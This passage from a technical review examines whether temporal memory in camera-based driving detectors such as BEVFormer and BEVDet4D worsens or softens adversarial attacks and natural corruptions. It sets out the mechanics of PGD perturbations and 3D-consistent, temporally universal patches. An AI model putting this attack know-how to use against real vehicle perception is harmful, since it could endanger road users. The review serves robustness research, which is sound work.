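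Changes unrelated to time move the attacked NDS by more than the 0.014 at issue. Replacing BEVDet's image network with a larger one raised it from 0.1069 to 0.1267. For DETR3D, a single-frame detector, sampling rare classes more often during training raised it from 0.1758 to 0.1953. Xie and colleagues ran every experiment on nuScenes-mini, a small subset of the dataset, and with the same random seed, so there is no estimate of how much the scores vary between runs.

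Relative to their clean scores, both sizes of BEVFormer do look worse under attack with history than without it. BEVFormer-Base keeps 38% of its clean NDS without history and 28% with it, and BEVFormer-Small keeps 50% and 33%. This is the strongest evidence for the claim in the detection scores, but it has two weaknesses. First, the clean scores come from the full validation split and the attacked scores from the small subset, whose scenes may be easier or harder, so the percentages are only approximate. Second, all of these detectors fall to an NDS between 0.1 and 0.22 under attack, so one that starts higher will lose a larger share regardless of what it stores.

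The results are more consistent when the history is clean. BEVDet4D and BEVDepth4D both beat their single-frame counterparts under all four attacks, by an average of 0.052 and 0.065 NDS respectively. BEVDet4D keeps 35% of its clean score, compared with 28% for BEVDet, and BEVDepth4D keeps 44%, compared with 37% for BEVDepth. Xie and colleagues conclude that clean temporal information significantly reduces the effect of the attack.

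That conclusion also needs qualification, because the two temporal detectors were already ahead by about 0.08 NDS on clean data, and the attack narrowed their lead. Most of the lead that remained came from the error terms in NDS rather than from finding more objects. BEVDet4D's mAP rose only from 0.063 to 0.077, which accounts for about 13% of its gain in NDS. The error terms account for the other 87%, and for 78% of BEVDepth4D's gain. Velocity is the most likely source, but this is a guess, since the averages do not separate the five errors. With clean history, BEVDet4D still missed nearly every object, though it described the few it found somewhat more accurately.

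### What the single-frame versions of BEVFormer are

A fair test of the effect of history would compare a temporal detector with a similar one trained to work from a single frame. BEVDet and BEVDepth qualify as the single-frame detector because they use no history. The no-history versions of BEVFormer probably don't, because they appear to be the temporal networks with history switched off.

Xie and colleagues do not state this, but several facts suggest it. They mark the models they retrained, and the no-history BEVFormers are not marked. These models' clean scores are also too low for networks trained for the task. Li and colleagues reported an NDS of 0.448 for BEVFormer without past frames, while Xie and colleagues report 0.413. BEVFormer-Small without history has a clean mAP of only 0.132, less than half that of BEVDet-R50, which uses much smaller images. The parameter counts are the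 same with and without history, but this is weak evidence because BEVFormer can run without history on the same weights, as it does at the first frame of every scene.

*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) lists almost identical clean scores for detectors labelled BEVFormer-S, so both studies seem to have used the same networks as baselines. *RoboBEV* tests ordinary corruptions such as fog and lost frames, and reports that long histories largely help against them.

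If the history was simply switched off, the networks were running in a state they had hardly been trained for, because Li and colleagues computed the loss only after building up a history. The baseline without history would then be weak before any attack. BEVFormer-Small loses more than half of its clean mAP without history, so this handicap could explain most of the advantage of having history under attack.

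The same bias makes the BEVFormer-Base result slightly stronger than it seems, since the model with perturbed history did no better on NDS than a handicapped baseline. But because of that bias, neither pair shows how a temporal BEVFormer under continuous attack compares with a good single-frame one. That would take a BEVFormer trained without history from the start. To measure error accumulation itself, it would be simpler and better to compare two runs of the same temporal network, with the current frame perturbed in both and the history perturbed in only one.

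The study's results for universal patches are similarly uncertain. Xie and colleagues list BEVFormer's average score against these patches, an NDS of 0.3018, among the results for detectors that use history. But their appendix, which gives the individual scores behind this average, describes the detector as BEVFormer-Base "without temporal information". These scores therefore cannot show whether history helps against a universal patch.

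### Perturbing both frames of BEVDet4D

Two years later, in 2025, Yang, Wang and colleagues tested BEVDet4D with perturbed history in *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*. Two of them had also worked on the original study. They perturbed only the last frame in one test and every frame in another. Their data came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and covered seven combinations of route and weather, with a set of sensors like that of nuScenes. When perturbing every frame, they generated the perturbation in 3D space and projected it into each image, so that it moved with the object.

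| Detector and class | mAP, no attack | mAP, last frame perturbed | mAP, every frame perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, cars | 0.22 | 0.00 | Does not apply |
| BEVDet, pedestrians | 0.14 | 0.00 | Does not apply |
| BEVDet4D, cars | Not reported | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| BEVDet4D, pedestrians | Not reported | 0.08 | 0.00 |

BEVDet, which uses only the current frame, detected nothing under attack. BEVDet4D kept an mAP of 0.15 for cars when its stored grid was clean, but this fell to zero when the attack also perturbed the earlier frame. Perturbed history therefore matters even in a fixed-window detector that stores only one past grid.

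It is doubtful whether this counts as accumulation. *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025) presents the same experiment and describes the continuous attack as "causing an accumulation of errors within the model through retained temporal data". The 2023 study uses the same words about BEVFormer. They fit a recurrent memory better than BEVDet4D, whose exposure reaches its maximum at the second perturbed frame. The attack can be described more plainly as removing the detector's last clean source of information. Some error comes from perturbed history, so the result fits the broad definition of error accumulation, but it does not show error growing over a sequence.

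Yang and colleagues found the same pattern across sensors when they also tested DAL, a detector that combines cameras with LiDAR. DAL still had an mAP of 0.20 for cars when they perturbed the camera images in every frame but left the LiDAR data clean. The mAP fell to zero when they perturbed the LiDAR data as well. In both experiments, an input that the attacker had not touched, either an older image or data from a different sensor, protected the detector.

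It is hard to tell how much the clean frame protected BEVDet4D, because there is no score for the detector without an attack. Its score of 0.15 could be most of its normal performance or well under half of it. The detectors were also weak on the simulated images to begin with, and an mAP of 0.00 doesn't show whether they could still have detected some objects under a milder continuous attack.

The two attacks on BEVDet4D also differed in method. For the last-frame attack, Yang and colleagues used the method they had developed for single-frame detectors, but for the continuous attack they built the perturbation in 3D. It is unclear from the description whether they optimised the last-frame perturbation against BEVDet4D with its clean history in place. In the 2022 study by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, most of the apparent benefit of clean history disappeared when the attacker optimised the noise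 for the frame under attack, and the same could be true here.

Yang and colleagues tested BEVFormer only with perturbations they had made for other detectors. These reduced its mAP from 0.24 to 0.07 for cars and from 0.13 to 0.03 for pedestrians. The perturbations were present in every frame, and there was no comparison test that perturbed only the last frame, so the result does not show how much of the drop came through BEVFormer's memory.

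### A false shift in one frame or in both

The 2025 scores are all mAP, which doesn't measure velocity error. Perturbing every frame can harm velocity estimates less than perturbing just one, and a small worked example shows why.

Suppose that a detector uses two frames 0.5 seconds apart, the interval between nuScenes keyframes, and estimates velocity from how far an object has moved between them. Let *s*<sub>t</sub> be the false shift that the attack causes in the object's position in the current frame, *s*<sub>t−1</sub> the false shift in the earlier frame, and Δ*t* the time between them. The false velocity is

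$$\Delta v = \frac{s_t - s_{t-1}}{\Delta t}.$$

| False shift, current frame | False shift, earlier frame | False velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | None | 1 m/s |
| None | 0.5 m | −1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m | None |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m in the opposite direction | 2 m/s |

If an attack perturbs only the current frame and makes a parked car appear half a metre nearer to the lane, the car also appears to be moving towards the lane at 1 m/s, a slow walking pace. An error that large reduces the velocity term in the NDS to zero for such an object, because the score caps velocity error at 1 m/s. If the attack shifts the car by the same half metre in both frames, the detector puts it in the wrong place but correctly finds it stationary. Clean history therefore does not always protect the detector, because the difference between the correct earlier position and the false current one looks like motion.

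A longer gap between frames makes the velocity estimate less sensitive to an error in either position. At the 1.25-second interval that Huang and Huang found best for BEVDet4D, the same half-metre shift in one frame gives a false velocity of 0.4 m/s.

Whether the shifts cancel depends on how the attacker produces them. If PGD is run separately on each frame from a new random start, nothing makes the two shifts match, and an attacker who wants a large velocity error can push the two positions in opposite directions. A patch fixed to a vehicle may cause a steadier shift because its appearance changes little over half a second, but a shift that grows from 0.4 to 0.5 metres between frames still produces a false velocity of 0.2 m/s.

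BEVDet4D predicts an object's displacement from a grid that contains the current and old features side by side, rather than by subtracting two positions, so equal shifts in the images might cancel only in part. An attack can also make the object vanish from one of the two grids, leaving no displacement to measure. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report BEVDet4D's velocity error under both timings, so it is unknown whether perturbing the second frame makes its velocity estimates better or worse.

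## One patch for a whole scene: the temporally universal patch attack

An attacker who sticks a printed pattern on a van can't change it as a car drives past. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested an attack with this restriction and found that detectors that use past frames scored higher than similar detectors that don't. In the same year, Xie and colleagues warned that errors can accumulate in BEVFormer when every frame is adversarial. The two findings concern different attacks and different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict.

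Zhu and colleagues mostly compare detectors that build a BEV grid with those that do not, using the nuScenes validation set. They report mAP and NDS on a scale from 0 to 100, so an NDS of 47.9 is the same as 0.479 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A patch with a position in the world

Zhu and colleagues treat the patch as a flat rectangle with a real size, attached to an object in 3D space. They call this a 3D consistent patch, and they draw it into the camera images in three steps:

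1. They use the object's annotated 3D box to work out where the four corners of the patch are.
2. For each camera, they multiply each corner by a projection matrix, which gives its position (x<sub>c</sub>, y<sub>c</sub>, z<sub>c</sub>) relative to the camera, and then divide by the depth to get the image position (x<sub>c</sub>/z<sub>c</sub>, y<sub>c</sub>/z<sub>c</sub>).
3. They stretch the patch over the four-sided area between the projected corners with a perspective transformation, and interpolate between its pixels.

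The patch therefore shrinks with distance and looks skewed from the side, as a real sticker would. Two cameras with overlapping views both show it in the right place. Each step is differentiable, so gradients can pass from the detector's loss back to the patch's colours.

In the temporally universal patch attack, the colours stay the same throughout a scene. Every object in the scene has its own patches on its surrounding surfaces. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub> be the patches for the *N* objects, *R* the drawing procedure, *x*<sub>t</sub> the images at frame *t*, *f* the detector, *y*<sub>t</sub> the correct boxes and *L* the loss that the detector minimised in training. The attacker solves

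$$\max_{p_1,\dots,p_N}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[L\big(f(R(x_t,\,p_1,\dots,p_N)),\;y_t\big)\Big],$$

where the expectation is the average over all frames of the scene.

These patches are universal only over time. The attacker fits them to one 20-second scene, which requires knowing in advance how every object in it will move relative to the car. The attack also requires access to every vehicle and pedestrian on the street, and *SABER* (2026) criticises attacks that alter the target vehicle as impractical.

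Zhu and colleagues also tested a category-specific patch, which must work on every object in its category, such as all cars or all pedestrians. They optimised each 100 by 100 pixel patch in three passes over the dataset. They then resized it and pasted it flat onto the image at the object's centre, so it always faced the camera.

### What the attacker loses by keeping the patch fixed

For a detector without history, a fixed patch can never do better than a new one for each frame. If *L*<sub>t</sub>(*p*) is the loss that patch *p* causes at frame *t*, then over *T* frames

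$$\max_{p}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(p)\;\le\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{p_t} L_t(p_t).$$

The two sides are equal only if one patch is the best choice at every frame. Otherwise the attacker has to compromise, because a colour change that hides a car at 40 metres may do nothing at 10 metres or make the car easier to detect.

The cost of this compromise depends on how far the gradients at different frames agree. Suppose that they all have the same length and that any two have a cosine similarity of *c*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For a small step of fixed length, the best common direction then raises the average loss by only

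$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(T-1)\,c}{T}}$$

of what separate steps for each frame would achieve. With the 40 or so keyframes in a nuScenes scene, this is 47% for *c* = 0.2 and 16% for *c* = 0. These values of *c* are only illustrations, as Zhu and colleagues did not measure how well the gradients agree.

The comparison is more complicated for a detector with memory, because the loss at frame *t* also depends on the patterns in earlier frames. An attacker who chose all 40 patterns jointly would do at least as well as one limited to a single pattern. But PGD applied frame by frame ignores how each perturbation affects later frames. A fixed patch optimised for the whole scene could therefore, in principle, do more damage through the memory than a new perturbation every half second, though the scores for BEVFormer show no evidence of this.

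### BEVFormer and DETR3D change places

Zhu and colleagues compared BEVFormer with DETR3D, a single-frame detector without a BEV grid. The table gives NDS with all patches at the 5% size setting, which is relative to object size.

| Attack | Attacker makes a new pattern for | DETR3D | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.2 | 47.9 |
| PGD on all pixels, ε = 1 | Each frame | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Patch in the image | Each object in each frame | 16.8 | 15.9 |
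| Category-specific patch | Each class of object | 29.5 | 35.9 |
| Temporally universal patch | Each object in a scene | 28.3 | 35.0 |

BEVFormer has a lower NDS than DETR3D when the attacker makes new patterns for each frame (15.9 compared with 16.8), and a higher one when the patterns have to be universal (35.9 compared with 29.5). DETR3D doesn't use past frames, but it also does much better against universal patches. Much of the weakness of universal patches is therefore unrelated to memory. BEVFormer's larger rise still needs to be explained.

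The PGD result is weak evidence that memory harms BEVFormer. Under this attack, BEVFormer and DETR3D had almost the same mAP, 1.6 and 1.8. Both missed nearly every object, and the difference in their NDS comes from the error terms for the few boxes that still matched. The NDS of BEVDet and BEVDepth, which don't use past frames, fell even lower, to 6.8 and 7.0.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the low scores of these detectors to the BEV grid. They found that PGD changed the image features of BEVFormer and DETR3D by similar amounts, so the difference in scores had to arise later in the network. In one example they visualised, the attack activated BEV cells where there was no object, and BEVFormer predicted boxes there. A recurrent detector could also store these activations and pass them to later frames. A PGD score for BEVFormer without history would help to show whether this happened, but Zhu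 and colleagues do not give one. The scores from Xie and colleagues are mixed. Under PGD against class, their larger BEVFormer had a lower NDS with history than without, while their smaller one had a higher NDS.

### The same detectors with and without history

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues compare BEVDet with BEVDet4D, and BEVFormer with a re-implemented version that uses no history. They report only the NDS at the 5% patch size.

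| Detector | No attack | Category-specific patch | Temporally universal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 37.2 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| BEVDet4D | Not reported | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| BEVFormer, no history | Not reported | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| BEVFormer, with history | 47.9 | 35.9 | 35.0 |

The detectors that use history score 3.0 to 5.9 points higher. Zhu and colleagues conclude that "temporal information fortifies robustness to universal attack along time". Without mAP scores, readers cannot tell whether these detectors found more objects or only described them better, for example by estimating their velocity more accurately.

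The version of BEVFormer without history also scores higher than DETR3D, by 2.0 points against the temporally universal patch and 3.4 against the category-specific one. With history, the lead is 6.7 and 6.4 points respectively. So BEVFormer would have overtaken DETR3D under universal patches even without a memory, and more than half of its lead in the category-specific test comes from something other than memory.

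### Allowing for clean accuracy

Detectors that use past frames also score higher without an attack, which may explain part of their lead under attack. Checking this requires the two clean scores missing from the table.

A good substitute for BEVDet4D's clean score is the NDS of 45.7 that Xie and colleagues report for a version with the same number of parameters as the BEVDet used here. If Zhu and colleagues tested the same version, history raised the clean score by 8.5 points but the score under the temporally universal patch by only 4.8. BEVDet4D lost more points to the attack than BEVDet did (28.2 compared with 24.5), but kept a slightly larger share of its clean score (38% compared with 34%). Under the category-specific patch, BEVDet4D and BEVDet kept 47% and 41% respectively.

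BEVFormer with history keeps 73% of its clean NDS of 47.9 under the temporally universal patch. The clean NDS of the version without history can be estimated from the larger BEVFormer, for which Li and colleagues reported 44.8 without past frames and 51.7 with them. Applying the same ratio to 47.9 gives 41.5, and with that clean score the version without history would also keep 73%. On this estimate, history did not reduce the relative damage from the temporally universal patch. If the clean score were lower, the version without history would have kept a larger share than the one with history. Under the category-specific patch, the same estimate implies that the version without history would have kept 79%, while the one with history kept 75%.

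This estimate is rough, since the benefit of history may differ between the two sizes of BEVFormer. The detector with history is still preferable in a car, because it has the higher score under attack. But the estimate weakens the claim that history makes the attack itself less effective.

The comparison with DETR3D has the same problem. BEVFormer leads by 5.7 points without an attack, and with temporally universal patches it leads by 6.7 points at the 5% setting and 5.8 at 10%. The attack lowered both detectors' scores by roughly the same number of points.

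Some of the damage may come from the patch hiding part of the object, which even a plain grey patch would do. Zhu and colleagues report no test with a random pattern. Li and colleagues found that using earlier frames helps BEVFormer detect partly hidden objects on clean data, so it might also help against a non-adversarial patch.

### Does history make the patch harder to find?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that BEVFormer scores higher because its prediction depends on stored features as well as the current images. The gradient for the same patch therefore changes with the contents of the memory, and more of these gradients cancel out when the attacker averages them over many frames. In the formula for the common step, the stored features would lower *c*.

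They did not test this by comparing the gradients with and without history. History could also have the opposite effect, because consecutive frames share most of their stored features, which might make their gradients more alike.

It also matters how the attacker computed the gradients. A patch affects the loss at frame *t* in two ways, and for BEVFormer, with stored features *B*<sub>t−1</sub>, the full gradient is

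$$\frac{dL_t}{dp} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial p}}_{\text{current images}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial B_{t-1}}\,\frac{dB_{t-1}}{dp}}_{\text{stored history}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues do not state whether they included the second term, and they write their objective as if the detector used only the current frame. Li and colleagues blocked these gradients when training BEVFormer, so an attack built on that training procedure would omit the term by default, and any damage through the memory would be incidental. *AdvMTO* later found that including these gradients only moderately strengthens a persistent-object attack on BEVFormer.

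BEVDet4D raises a similar doubt. The attack's definition implies that the patches should appear in both frames the detector uses, but the appendix does not describe how Zhu and colleagues handled the older frame. If they left it clean, the 4.8-point gain would be another case of clean history weakening a single-frame attack, for which Xie and colleagues measured a gain of about 5 points.

If history does make a good patch harder to find, the higher score partly reflects a poor search, and an attacker with a better method could still find a patch that works. Xie and colleagues show that direct optimisation can miss a much more harmful patch even without history. They optimised a universal patch against BEVFormer with its history off, and it reduced the NDS to 0.314, hardly below the 0.318 for a random pattern of the same size. A patch optimised against FCOS3D, a detector that processes each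 camera image separately, reduced the same BEVFormer's NDS to 0.260. That attack used one patch for all classes and aimed for specific wrong labels, so it is only a loose parallel.

History may also help for a reason unrelated to the search. A fixed patch works better from some distances and angles than from others, and a frame in which it fails leaves good features in the memory. Suppose that a patch hides a car in 70% of frames, and that a detector with one past frame finds the car if it is visible in either frame. If the frames were independent, the detector would miss the car only 49% of the time. A new perturbation for every frame might hide the car in 98% of frames, and the same detector would miss it 96% of the time. Consecutive frames show a patch from nearly the same angle, so the real benefit would be smaller, but this effect would explain why history helps more against a universal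 patch than against a frame-by-frame attack.

A longer search, with several random starts and gradients propagated through the history, would help decide between the two explanations. If BEVFormer's advantage disappeared, the original search was too weak; if it remained, that would suggest that the memory itself protects the detector.

### How both 2023 findings can be true

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

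| | Xie and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | New for each frame | Fixed for a scene, or for a class of objects |
| Attacker's aim | Highest loss on each frame separately | Highest average loss over many frames |
| BEVFormer without history | Apparently the same network with history switched off | Re-implemented version |
| BEVDet4D's older frame | Clean | Should contain the patches, but not described |
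| Data for the attacks | nuScenes-mini | nuScenes validation set |
| Change in attacked NDS with history, BEVFormer | −1.4 points (Base), +2.8 (Small) | +3.0 and +4.7 points |

The most important difference is the type of attack. A perturbation computed for each frame damages almost every set of features that BEVFormer stores, while a fixed universal patch damages them unevenly. Optimisation adds to the difference, because a universal patch is harder to find and the attacker may have optimised it without accounting for its effect on later frames through the stored features.

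The baselines must also differ, because Zhu and colleagues' BEVFormer without history scores higher under attack (30.3) than Xie and colleagues' small BEVFormer does without history on clean data (26.2). Zhu and colleagues probably trained their re-implemented version to work from a single frame, which would make it the fairer baseline.

The scores do not conflict for BEVFormers of the same size. The BEVFormer that Zhu and colleagues tested matches BEVFormer-Small in parameter count and clean score, and Xie and colleagues also found that BEVFormer-Small did better under attack with history than without. Only Xie and colleagues' larger BEVFormer had a lower average NDS with history.

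The claims also rest on different comparisons. Error accumulation is about the difference between perturbed and clean history, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared perturbed history with no history. If a detector did best with clean history, worse with perturbed history and worst with none, errors would accumulate but history would still help.

The temporally universal patch provides some evidence about longer sequences. Xie and colleagues measured feature errors in BEVFormer only up to frame 11, but here the patches stay on the objects for a whole scene. BEVFormer still averaged an NDS of 35.0, which would be unlikely if the damage grew with every memory update. A slower decline is still possible, because a detector whose score fell steadily from 42 to 28 over each scene would also average about 35. Zhu and colleagues do not break the scores down by time within a scene.

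## Error growth without an attacker: persistent blur, snow and lost frames

Camera images can also stay bad for minutes without an attacker, because of snow, darkness or a broken camera. These conditions are a useful control for the attack experiments because the history is also bad, but nobody has chosen the input to cause harm. The main evidence comes from *RoboBEV*, a 2023 benchmark by Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues. Xie was also first author on the attack study from the same year. *RoboBEV* treats attacks as worst-case tests and natural corruptions as average-case tests.

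### Eight corruptions

Xie and colleagues made copies of the nuScenes validation images with eight types of corruption, each at three levels of severity, and ran 26 detectors on them without retraining. The scores below are for the larger BEVFormer, averaged over the three levels.

| Corruption | Effect on the images | NDS, no history | NDS, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.413 | 0.517 |
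| Bright | Too much light | 0.382 | 0.418 |
| Dark | Too little light | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| Fog | Less contrast and detail | 0.366 | 0.407 |
| Snow | Falling flakes | 0.179 | 0.186 |
| Motion Blur | Smearing, as at high speed | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| Color Quant | Fewer colour levels | 0.321 | 0.351 |
| Camera Crash | The same cameras stay blank throughout | 0.288 | 0.315 |
| Frame Lost | Each camera drops out at random, moment by moment | 0.264 | 0.302 |

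Camera Crash and Frame Lost differ only in their pattern over time. Camera Crash removes two, four or five of the six cameras, depending on severity. Frame Lost removes each image with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6, so the average number of missing images is the same.

### Corruption error and resilience rate

The benchmark has two measures of robustness, both based on NDS. Corruption error compares a detector's shortfall from a perfect score with that of DETR3D, the single-frame baseline. For corruption *i* at severity levels *l*,

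$$\mathrm{CE}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\big(1-\mathrm{NDS}_{i,l}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\big(1-\mathrm{NDS}^{\mathrm{DETR3D}}_{i,l}\big)}.$$

Resilience rate is the share of its own clean score that a detector keeps:

$$\mathrm{RR}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\mathrm{NDS}_{i,l}}{3\,\mathrm{NDS}_{\mathrm{clean}}}.$$

Xie and colleagues express corruption error and resilience rate as percentages and average each over the eight corruptions. A corruption error below 100% is better than DETR3D's, and a higher resilience rate is better. In snow, for example, BEVFormer's NDS of 0.186 gives a corruption error of 100.7% and a resilience rate of 35.9%.

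A change that raises a detector's clean score can improve its corruption error but lower its resilience rate. This may happen, for example, if the change adds ten points on clean images and three on corrupted ones.

### What history did for BEVFormer and BEVerse

This is what happened to BEVFormer. BEVerse, a fixed-window detector, improved on both measures.

| Detector | Clean NDS, without → with history | Mean corruption error | Mean resilience rate |
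|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-Base | 0.413 → 0.517 | 101.87 → 97.97 | 69.33 → 60.40 |
| BEVFormer-Small | 0.262 → 0.479 | 114.43 → 102.40 | 76.87 → 59.07 |
| BEVerse-Tiny | 0.160 → 0.467 | 137.25 → 110.67 | 28.24 → 48.60 |
| BEVerse-Small | 0.268 → 0.495 | 132.13 → 107.82 | 29.54 → 49.57 |

(The benchmark's summary gives 117.82 for BEVerse-Small and 101.23 for BEVFormer-Small, but its scores for the individual corruptions average to the values shown here.)

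BEVFormer-Base scored higher with corrupted history than with none under all eight corruptions, but the gain from history shrank from 0.105 NDS on clean images to an average of 0.026 on corrupted ones.

Xie and colleagues conjecture that errors accumulate in BEVFormer's stored BEV features because the detector keeps updating them, whereas BEVerse discards frames that leave its window. The comparison with BEVerse gives this little support. Without history, BEVerse-Tiny has a clean mAP of only 0.083, while BEVDet, with the same type of image network and the same image size, reaches 0.308 from a single frame. BEVerse without history was barely working before any corruption, so almost any comparison with it would favour history. BEVDet is a fairer baseline, and BEVerse's resilience rate of 48.60 is only a small improvement on BEVDet's 46.26.

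BEVFormer's low resilience rate does not depend on a weak baseline in the same way. Xie and colleagues ran DETR3D at the same image size as BEVFormer-Base and found a resilience rate of 70.77, close to that of BEVFormer-Base without history.

The drop could still have a simpler cause than accumulation, namely poor velocity estimates on corrupted images. Blurred or dark images make an object's position uncertain in both the current frame and the previous one, so a velocity estimate would suffer even if the memory went back only one frame. BEVFormer-Base's velocity error rises from 0.39 metres per second on clean images to between 0.74 and 1.09 on corrupted ones. BEVerse-Tiny's also rises under every corruption, from 0.33 metres per second to between 0.50 and 0.98. On clean images, history helps BEVFormer most with velocity, and putting the published errors into the NDS formula shows that velocity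 accounts for about half of the lead that history loses. In mAP, which ignores velocity, the detector keeps 46% of its clean score with history and 50% without, a much smaller gap than the one in resilience rate.

An experiment could test the conjecture by running BEVFormer on the same snowy frame after one, two, four or eight other snowy frames, with clean frames before those. If old errors persist, the score should keep falling as the snowy stretch gets longer. *AdvMTO* tests an adversarial object with a procedure that would also work here, rebuilding the detector's memory from the scene's earlier frames for each test case. A second experiment could compare recurrent fusion with a fixed window by training the same network with each, which would remove the many other differences between BEVFormer and BEVerse.

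### The feature error, frame by frame

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) provided more direct evidence in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, an extended version of the benchmark that they revised in 2025. They ran BEVFormer on corrupted sequences with and without history, and compared the BEV features at each frame with those from clean images. With history, the error tended to grow over consecutive corrupted frames, which they attribute to accumulation, but it stayed below the error without history at every frame. In the attack study, BEVFormer's feature error stopped rising after the third frame.

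The comparison favours history, because Xie and colleagues used the same reference for both versions. Let *B*<sub>t</sub> be the features from clean images with history, and let a tilde mark features from corrupted images, with *S̃*<sub>t</sub> for the version without history. The two errors are the mean squares of

$$\tilde B_t - B_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde S_t - B_t .$$

The version without history would have an error even on perfect images, because its features lack the information from earlier frames that *B*<sub>t</sub> contains. Part of the apparent benefit of history therefore arises because only the detector with history is compared with its own clean features. Comparing *S̃*<sub>t</sub> with clean features from the version without history would remove this bias.

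The growth could also have two causes. Wrong features may survive from one update to the next. But the clean reference also improves as its memory fills, for instance with a pedestrian who was visible two seconds ago and is now behind a van. A detector running in snow may never have detected that pedestrian, so the gap between the two sets of features widens even if no wrong feature persists. Both effects come from bad history and count as error accumulation, but they need different remedies, because filtering the memory could remove a false object but can't restore a pedestrian who was never stored.

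### Longer histories and missing cameras

If bad history were harmful in itself, a detector that uses more of it should be less resilient. This can be tested on SOLOFusion, which also has a fixed window, because Xie and colleagues ran it with a short history, a long history of 16 past frames, and both combined.

| SOLOFusion version | Clean NDS | Resilience, Camera Crash | Resilience, Frame Lost | Mean resilience |
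|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.391 | 65.04 | 56.18 | 61.45 |
| Long | 0.485 | 65.13 | 51.34 | 64.42 |
| Combined | 0.538 | 70.73 | 64.37 | 64.53 |

The long history was better than the short one under all six corruptions that degrade images without removing them. It made no difference when cameras were missing, and it was worse when frames were randomly lost. The combined version did much better in both cases, and its 70.73 under Camera Crash is the highest of any detector in the benchmark. But it was less resilient than the long version in darkness, snow, blur and bright light, so the two have almost the same mean.

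Some of the combined version's advantage may come from being trained with rare classes shown more often. On the benchmark's project page, Xie, Kong and colleagues mark it as the only one of the three trained this way. The same change raised DETR3D's resilience under Camera Crash by about one point, so it probably does not explain the whole gain of more than five points.

History can help with a dead camera because objects move from one camera's view into another's. A parked van that the front camera saw a second ago may now be beside the car, where the side camera is blank. Under Frame Lost, the side camera may also have seen the van half a second earlier. In an example from Xie and colleagues, BEVFormer still predicts objects in the area of a lost front-left image under Frame Lost, but none there under Camera Crash. The difference is smaller in the average scores, where history raised BEVFormer-Base's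 mAP by 0.034 under Frame Lost and by 0.031 under Camera Crash.

PETRv2, which adds an earlier frame to PETR's input, keeps 86% of its clean NDS, while PETR keeps 65%. PETRv2's unusually good result may be due to an uncorrupted earlier frame. The benchmark contains 866,736 images, exactly 24 copies of the six images from each of the 6,019 validation keyframes, so it has no corrupted copies of the unlabelled images between keyframes. If PETRv2 took its earlier frame from those images, that frame was clean unless the evaluators corrupted it separately. Xie and colleagues do not state which images PETRv2 used.

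A later recurrent detector, *OnlineBEV* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2025), weakens the idea that recurrent fusion is inherently less robust. The paper tests it against SOLOFusion with a window of 17 frames.

| Input | SOLOFusion NDS | OnlineBEV NDS |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.4 | 54.5 |
| Motion blur | 46.9 | 51.5 |
| Occlusion | 42.3 | 48.8 |

OnlineBEV kept 94% of its clean score under blur and 90% under occlusion, compared with 88% and 79% for SOLOFusion. Before fusing, it compares the stored grid with the current one to estimate how objects have moved, and shifts the old features to match. Koh and colleagues also trained it so that the aligned history predicts the same objects as the current grid. They did not test whether the alignment or this training caused the better scores on corrupted images. Their blur was also probably milder than *RoboBEV*'s, under which SOLOFusion's combined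 version kept only 68%. But the result shows that a recurrent detector can be more resilient than one with a long fixed window.

Researchers still treat contaminated memory as a problem. *RCT-AD* (2026) notes that blur, occlusion and sensor noise can enter a detector's memory and affect later predictions, and that few methods select historical information by how reliable it is. *RESBev* (2026) finds that temporal context helps, but that fusing corrupted features directly may pass anomalies on.

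### Training on corrupted images

Training on corrupted images can prevent much of the damage without changing the detector's memory. When Xie and colleagues added the benchmark's corruptions to BEVFormer's training data, its mean resilience rate rose from 0.6040 to 0.7427, while its clean NDS hardly changed, from 0.5174 to 0.5169. NDS rose from 0.186 to 0.381 in snow and from 0.270 to 0.403 under motion blur. It rose by only 0.011 with crashed cameras and 0.005 with lost frames, where images are missing and training can't supply them.

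DETR3D, which has no memory, gained about as much, from 0.7077 to 0.8506. This suggests that the improvement came mainly from better processing of each image rather than from a memory that had learned to discard errors. BEVFormer still trailed DETR3D in resilience by about as much as before. Xie and colleagues advise against using this training when comparing detectors on the benchmark, because testing a detector on corruptions it was trained on shows little about how its design handles unfamiliar ones.

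### Why an attack can accumulate more

Snow and an adversarial perturbation may both be present in every frame, but the errors they cause add up differently. The crude model of a recurrent memory, with its limit of *d*/(1 − *r*), assumes that every frame's error *d* points in the same direction. If the directions are random and unrelated, the errors partly cancel, and the typical total is only

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

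| Fraction surviving, *r* | Same direction every frame | Unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1.6*d* | 1.1*d* |
| 0.9 | 10*d* | 2.3*d* |

Some of the error from natural corruption repeats across frames and can build up. Snowflakes change from frame to frame, but darkness weakens every image in much the same way, and a dead camera always leaves the same part of the surroundings blank. This error is not directed at a particular wrong answer, such as placing one cyclist two metres too far to the left. A PGD attack computes each frame's perturbation to increase the detector's loss, so the effects on the output tend to agree even when the pixel patterns differ.

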